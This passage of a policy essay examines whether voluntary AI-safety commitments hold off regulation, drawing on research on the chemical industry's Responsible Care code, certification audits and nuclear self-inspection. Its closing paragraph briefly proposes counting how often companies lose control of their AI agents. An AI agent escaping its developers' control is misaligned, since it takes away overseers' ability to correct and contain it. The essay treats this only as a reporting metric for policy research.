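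Britain has approached the problem through international principles. In early December Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments that grew out of a meeting King Charles III hosted in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, which runs conferences on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted them. The signatories agreed to build AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control of it. LaCasse writes that it is unclear how binding the principles are. Even if they are binding, they would be difficult to enforce because there is no agreed test for whether a model is honest by design.

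British prime minister Andy Burnham wants governments to make commitments too. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China, so an agreement could reach developers that neither the White House accord nor California's law covers. But the group works by consensus and cannot penalize its members. The Trump administration would also have to accept international language on oversight while opposing regulation at home. Burnham has indicated that the international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although a parliamentary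 committee had called for such a law in September.

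## Studies of whether self-regulation holds off law

The White House accord and the international principles that Britain wants might make AI laws less likely, or laws might follow anyway. Researchers have studied this question mostly by looking at pollution, because American chemical companies adopted a voluntary code in the late 1980s and factories must report how much pollution they release.

### How much effort stops a campaign

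*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents an economic model of pre-emptive self-regulation. In the model, people who want a law have to organize, pay for research and lobbying, and keep going while the industry lobbies against them. They will do this only if the law would improve their lives enough to justify the money and effort. Companies that regulate themselves first can shrink that improvement until a campaign is no longer worthwhile.

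Suppose a pollution law would bring residents benefits worth 100, and a campaign for it would cost them 40. The residents stand to gain 60. If the factories voluntarily make cuts worth 60, the residents already have as much as a campaign would get them, so they stay at home. If a campaign costs only 20, the factories must deliver 80. With *B* for the benefits of the law and *C* for the cost of the campaign, the voluntary effort *V* that stops a campaign is

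*V* = *B* − *C*

So anything that makes campaigning cheaper produces more voluntary effort, even if nobody ever campaigns and no law passes.

In this example, nobody is worse off than they would have been after a campaign. The residents end up with 60 either way, and the factories do less than the law would have required. But this depends on the same people paying for the campaign and benefiting from it. If a small group would have paid the 40 on everyone's behalf, everyone else gets 60 instead of the 100 they could have had.

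The example also assumes that campaigns always succeed. Suppose one succeeds with probability *p*, and the factories keep up their voluntary cuts if it fails. The residents then stay at home if *p* × (*B* − *V*) is no more than *C*, which means that the factories need to deliver only

*V* = *B* − *C*/*p*

If the campaign costs 40 and has a 50% chance of success, voluntary cuts worth 20 are enough to prevent it. If the chance is 40% or less, the factories face no campaign even if they do nothing. In this version of the model, companies volunteer very little when a legislature is deadlocked.

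Maxwell and colleagues tested their model on American companies' releases of toxic chemicals. They had no direct measure of the threat of regulation, so they used growth in the membership of conservation groups, because people who are already organized can campaign more easily. When this measure rose, companies cut their releases.

That result fits the model, but conservation groups can influence companies in other ways. Innes and Sam (2008) list several other motives for voluntary pollution cuts, including avoiding boycotts, future liability and frequent inspections. A company may also cut its pollution to encourage, rather than prevent, a stricter standard that would cost its rivals more. OpenAI's request that California strengthen SB 53 could be an example, since the company had just tightened its own safeguards.

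Delay is harder to capture in a model where everything happens once. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad (2017) modeled a company, activists who can boycott it, and a regulator who may step in as time passes. The option of self-regulation helps the activists when there is no regulator, because their boycott can force the company to change, but it helps the company when there is one, because the company regulates itself to keep the regulator out. According to the paper, self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. The American nanomaterials program probably led to delays too.

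### When nobody can measure the effort

Residents can respond to a company's cuts in toxic releases only if they know about them. Since 1987, factories have had to report these releases to the EPA, so anyone can compare a company's claims with the figures it reported. If nobody can test a risk, campaigners have to rely on what they believe about companies' efforts to reduce it.

The residents might overestimate the cuts. If the factories make cuts worth 20 but persuade the residents that they are worth 60, the residents never start their campaign and lose 40 without knowing it.

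Residents might also believe too little of what companies claim. Suppose they think that half the companies claiming cuts worth 60 are telling the truth and the other half have done nothing. They will value the claim at 30 and campaign anyway. An honest company then gets no protection from its efforts and has less reason to make them. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compare this to the market for used cars, where buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones offer an average price and the owners of good cars stop selling. They add that an industry code can make the problem worse, because companies that would have revealed something about themselves by responding differently to criticism all point to the same code instead.

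In the model, an untestable risk also makes a campaign for a law more expensive and less likely to succeed, because campaigners can't show legislators how much good the law would do. Both effects reduce the effort companies need to make to hold off a law. A disclosure duty would therefore be useful even to a government that wanted to leave everything else voluntary. If outsiders could see which companies were making an effort, honest companies would get credit for it and the others would have to do more.

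### Experiments on support for regulation

The model assumes that voluntary measures change the minds of people who would otherwise press for a law. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this in experiments on voters, activists and government officials. They recruited the activists with help from Audubon, an American bird conservation group. The researchers described voluntary environmental programs to participants and measured how much government regulation they then wanted.

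Relatively modest programs made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. This makes sense, because a law binds even the companies that would refuse to join a voluntary code.

Opinions given in an experiment may not match votes in a legislature. In a real dispute, opponents would point out the program's weaknesses, and an official would also hear from lobbyists and party leaders. The participants also did not have to find out for themselves whether the companies were keeping their promises, which is the hardest part when a risk cannot be tested.

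In other experiments, however, public support for a law sometimes rose when companies announced that they would make the changes it would require, though this depended on people's politics. One explanation is that companies' actions can draw attention to a problem that needs regulation.

The two results may be compatible, because the proposed laws were different. Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules that went well beyond what companies were already doing, while the other experiments asked about laws that would make companies' existing practices compulsory. A voluntary code may therefore make it easier to pass a law that copies it and harder to pass one that goes further. If so, the White House accord could help a bill that makes its promises mandatory but hurt Amodei's stricter plan.

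### Did Responsible Care reduce pollution?

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The industry's American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a code it made a condition of membership. According to the National Academies, trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government consider untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

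Like today's AI safety frameworks, Responsible Care let each company set its own targets. It contained more than 100 management practices but did not specify how far a company had to reduce its pollution. Each company assessed its own progress every year in a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". As of 2000, the association had never expelled a member for breaking the code.

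The code's effect is hard to measure because companies chose whether to join. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes three problems with voluntary codes. Bad performers may join to improve their image (adverse selection), members may sign the code and then do little (moral hazard), and companies may benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it (free riding). Adverse selection is the biggest obstacle for researchers, because if members pollute more than other companies, the code may have failed or may have attracted the dirtiest companies.

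King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each facility's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and scored it by how far its actual emissions were above or below that prediction. Companies with worse scores were more likely to be members.

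After the code began, members improved their scores more slowly than other companies did. To account for self-selection, King and Lenox also compared companies with themselves before and after they joined or left. This removes the effect of any lasting difference between members and other companies, such as older equipment. The harmful effect was no longer statistically significant in this comparison, but few companies had changed their membership after 1990, so there was little data. King and Lenox were more confident that the code had not helped than that it had done harm.

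The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report great progress. Only the comparison with nonmembers showed that membership had not sped up the cuts. This may be because the code drew critics' attention to nonmembers, which then improved faster.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, criticized those estimates and dealt with self-selection differently. They looked for what economists call an instrument, something that would push a company to join but would not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. For example, if regulators in New Jersey put pressure on a Dow Chemical plant there, Dow has to clean up that plant whether or not it joins Responsible Care. Joining then costs the company less, so all its plants are more likely to become members. But pressure in New Jersey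 gives Dow no direct reason to cut pollution at a plant in Louisiana. If pollution in Louisiana changes anyway, membership is a plausible cause.

A study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 estimated that membership in the self-regulation program raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside it. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase equaled roughly four years of progress. The size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier draft, based on 2,735 plants, found increases of 7–9% in only some of its calculations and no clear effect in the rest.

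The method also fails if events in New Jersey directly affect Louisiana. Membership would look better than it was if Dow developed a cleaner process for one plant and used it at both, and worse if Dow moved its dirtiest production to Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical checks for these problems, but such checks cannot rule them all out.

King and Lenox suggest that joining a safety program could increase pollution because membership worked like insurance. A company accused of negligence could say that it had followed the industry's accepted practice, and it could reduce its efforts once outside pressure eased.

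### Accidents and outside certification

The evidence on accidents is much more favorable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, found that membership in the program prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. They used regulatory pressure over pollution as an instrument because it could push a company to join but should not have affected accidents directly.

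They also tried matching, which compares members with non-members that have similar recorded characteristics, and found a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter of the first estimate. Matching cannot correct for unrecorded differences, such as how careful a company's managers are. Even the smaller figure implied savings of $180 million a year, so the program seems to have been worthwhile as a way to reduce accidents, although the size of the benefit is unknown.

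A likely reason the same code reduced accidents but not pollution is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while much of the damage from pollution falls on other people. Companies therefore had good reason to use the association's advice on preventing explosions. If this is right, AI companies will be most reliable about voluntary measures that also protect themselves, such as preventing outages, and least reliable about dangers that fall mainly on the public.

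The effect on accidents may not have lasted. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) found no significant benefit from membership between 1995 and 2010. Other companies may have caught up by then, or the program may have mattered most in the years just after Bhopal.

Critics had long complained that outsiders could not check on members. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign group, phoned 192 member facilities and asked nine questions about policies that the program required them to make public. Only about 19 answered all nine. The association added voluntary reviews by other companies in 1996, but the group repeated its survey in 1998 and found only a quarter of facilities willing and able to share the required information.

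From 2005 the association required every member to be certified by an independent auditing firm. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared the change in emissions at members' plants after that date with the change at other chemical plants, using 821 plants in total. The study used instrumental variables to account for companies choosing whether to join. On average, certification had no detectable effect on emissions. Li and colleagues found no significant effect on accidents either.

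The auditors' criteria help to explain this. Certification required a company to have a system for setting environmental goals and assessing its progress, but did not require any particular level of emissions, so a heavily polluting plant could pass if its paperwork was in order (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*). Audits under the White House accord could have the same problem if they check only the companies' controls.

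Outside certification has a better record under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that also certifies systems without setting an emissions level. The two studies that Vidovic and colleagues consider the most systematic found that certified facilities cut their pollution more than uncertified ones. Management audits therefore sometimes help, but on this evidence they are an unreliable substitute for checking results.

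### Schemes with a regulator behind them

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear operators set up to inspect one another. Joseph Rees, a political scientist who studied the institute, concluded that it greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The institute could show its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had the power to close a plant and which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute did so twice, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

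The nuclear industry also had the advantages of fewer companies and regulation that limited competition between them, so a careful operator was less likely to lose customers to a careless one. It is hard to say how much of the institute's success came from the commission and how much from these conditions.

In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that effective programs use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members, and that they also need clear and impartial checks, often by third parties. The certification studies suggest that checks are not enough without discipline, because the chemical companies had outside auditors and still did no better than their competitors.

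Vidovic and Khanna (2011) note that regulators in Japan and Europe can use the threat of stricter rules to get companies to join a voluntary scheme. Mexico's Clean Industry Program rewards certified companies by letting them delay inspections and possible fines. Both approaches require companies to believe that the regulator will act.

Without such a regulator, a voluntary agreement may be a sign that the threat of law has already failed. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argues that governments may turn to weak voluntary agreements when political opposition has made an environmental tax impossible. An observer might then conclude that the agreement had prevented the tax, even though opposition caused both the agreement and the lack of a tax. The same caution applies to the September 2026 accord, because the Senate talks had stalled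 before the companies signed it.

### Laws that caught up with the code

Responsible Care did not hold off government regulation for long. Vidovic and colleagues report that government rules covered 13% of the code's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002. In 1992, for example, the federal workplace safety agency set a compulsory standard for preventing accidents in chemical processes. According to Vidovic and colleagues, companies had begun to distance themselves from the program by 2002 because, once they had adopted its practices, it gave them no further way to improve.

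These figures fit poorly with the claim that self-regulation holds off law, at least over a decade or more. They also support the opposite claim, that voluntary codes supply the content of later statutes, less than they seem to. Legislators may have copied the code, or the industry may have correctly anticipated the law and written similar rules first. The trade association created the program partly because it expected stricter regulation after Bhopal. Copying is easier to demonstrate when a law refers to the earlier text, as the Cambridge ordinance did with the NIH guidelines.

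A law can also match most of a voluntary code even if it is late and weak. The percentages do not show when each rule would have been passed without Responsible Care, or whether it would have been stricter. Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, thought the program's weaknesses justified regulating the industry differently, and recommended a tripartite system that gave government and public interest groups a role alongside the companies.

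### What carries over to AI

Researchers could not do for AI safety frameworks today what the Responsible Care studies did for that program. King and Lenox studied about 1,500 companies, most of them outside the program, and used emissions data that the law required from all but the smallest facilities. Only about a dozen AI companies have published frameworks, and they have no common measure of harm to report. Even the scores for the 2023 White House commitments measured disclosure rather than safety.

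The small number of AI companies could make self-regulation work better than it did in the chemical industry. A company that dominates an industry suffers much of the damage when the industry's reputation falls, so it may be willing to pay for precautions even if others do not. A few companies can also watch one another more easily than many can. But AI companies compete much harder than nuclear operators did, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both cited competitors' behavior as a reason to loosen their own commitments.

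An AI company can also reverse its voluntary measures more easily. A factory that has installed a scrubber to clean its exhaust gases will probably keep it after a campaign ends, but an AI company can cancel a test or rewrite its framework in an afternoon. Zhu found that companies often do not clearly announce such changes. In the worked example, residents who called off a campaign in return for cuts worth 60 kept those cuts. If the factories could quietly reduce them to 30 the following year, the residents would have to notice the change and be ready to organize again at any time.

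If the model is right, AI companies will promise the most while a law seems likely and may retreat once that threat has passed. The new Congress will provide a rough test in 2027. If the six signatories of the accord strengthen their promises while Democrats are drafting bills and weaken them after the bills fail, that will be evidence that they were trying to pre-empt a law. If they keep the promises after the threat has gone, other motives, such as liability or a sincere fear of catastrophe, would better explain their behavior.

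Better data would allow a more direct study. Even without an agreed measure of catastrophic risk, companies could count how often they lose control of their agents. If large developers had to report every such case and how many hours their agents ran, researchers could see whether the rate falls after Illinois's compulsory audits begin in 2028. They would still lack a good comparison group, because the audits will start for all large developers at once.
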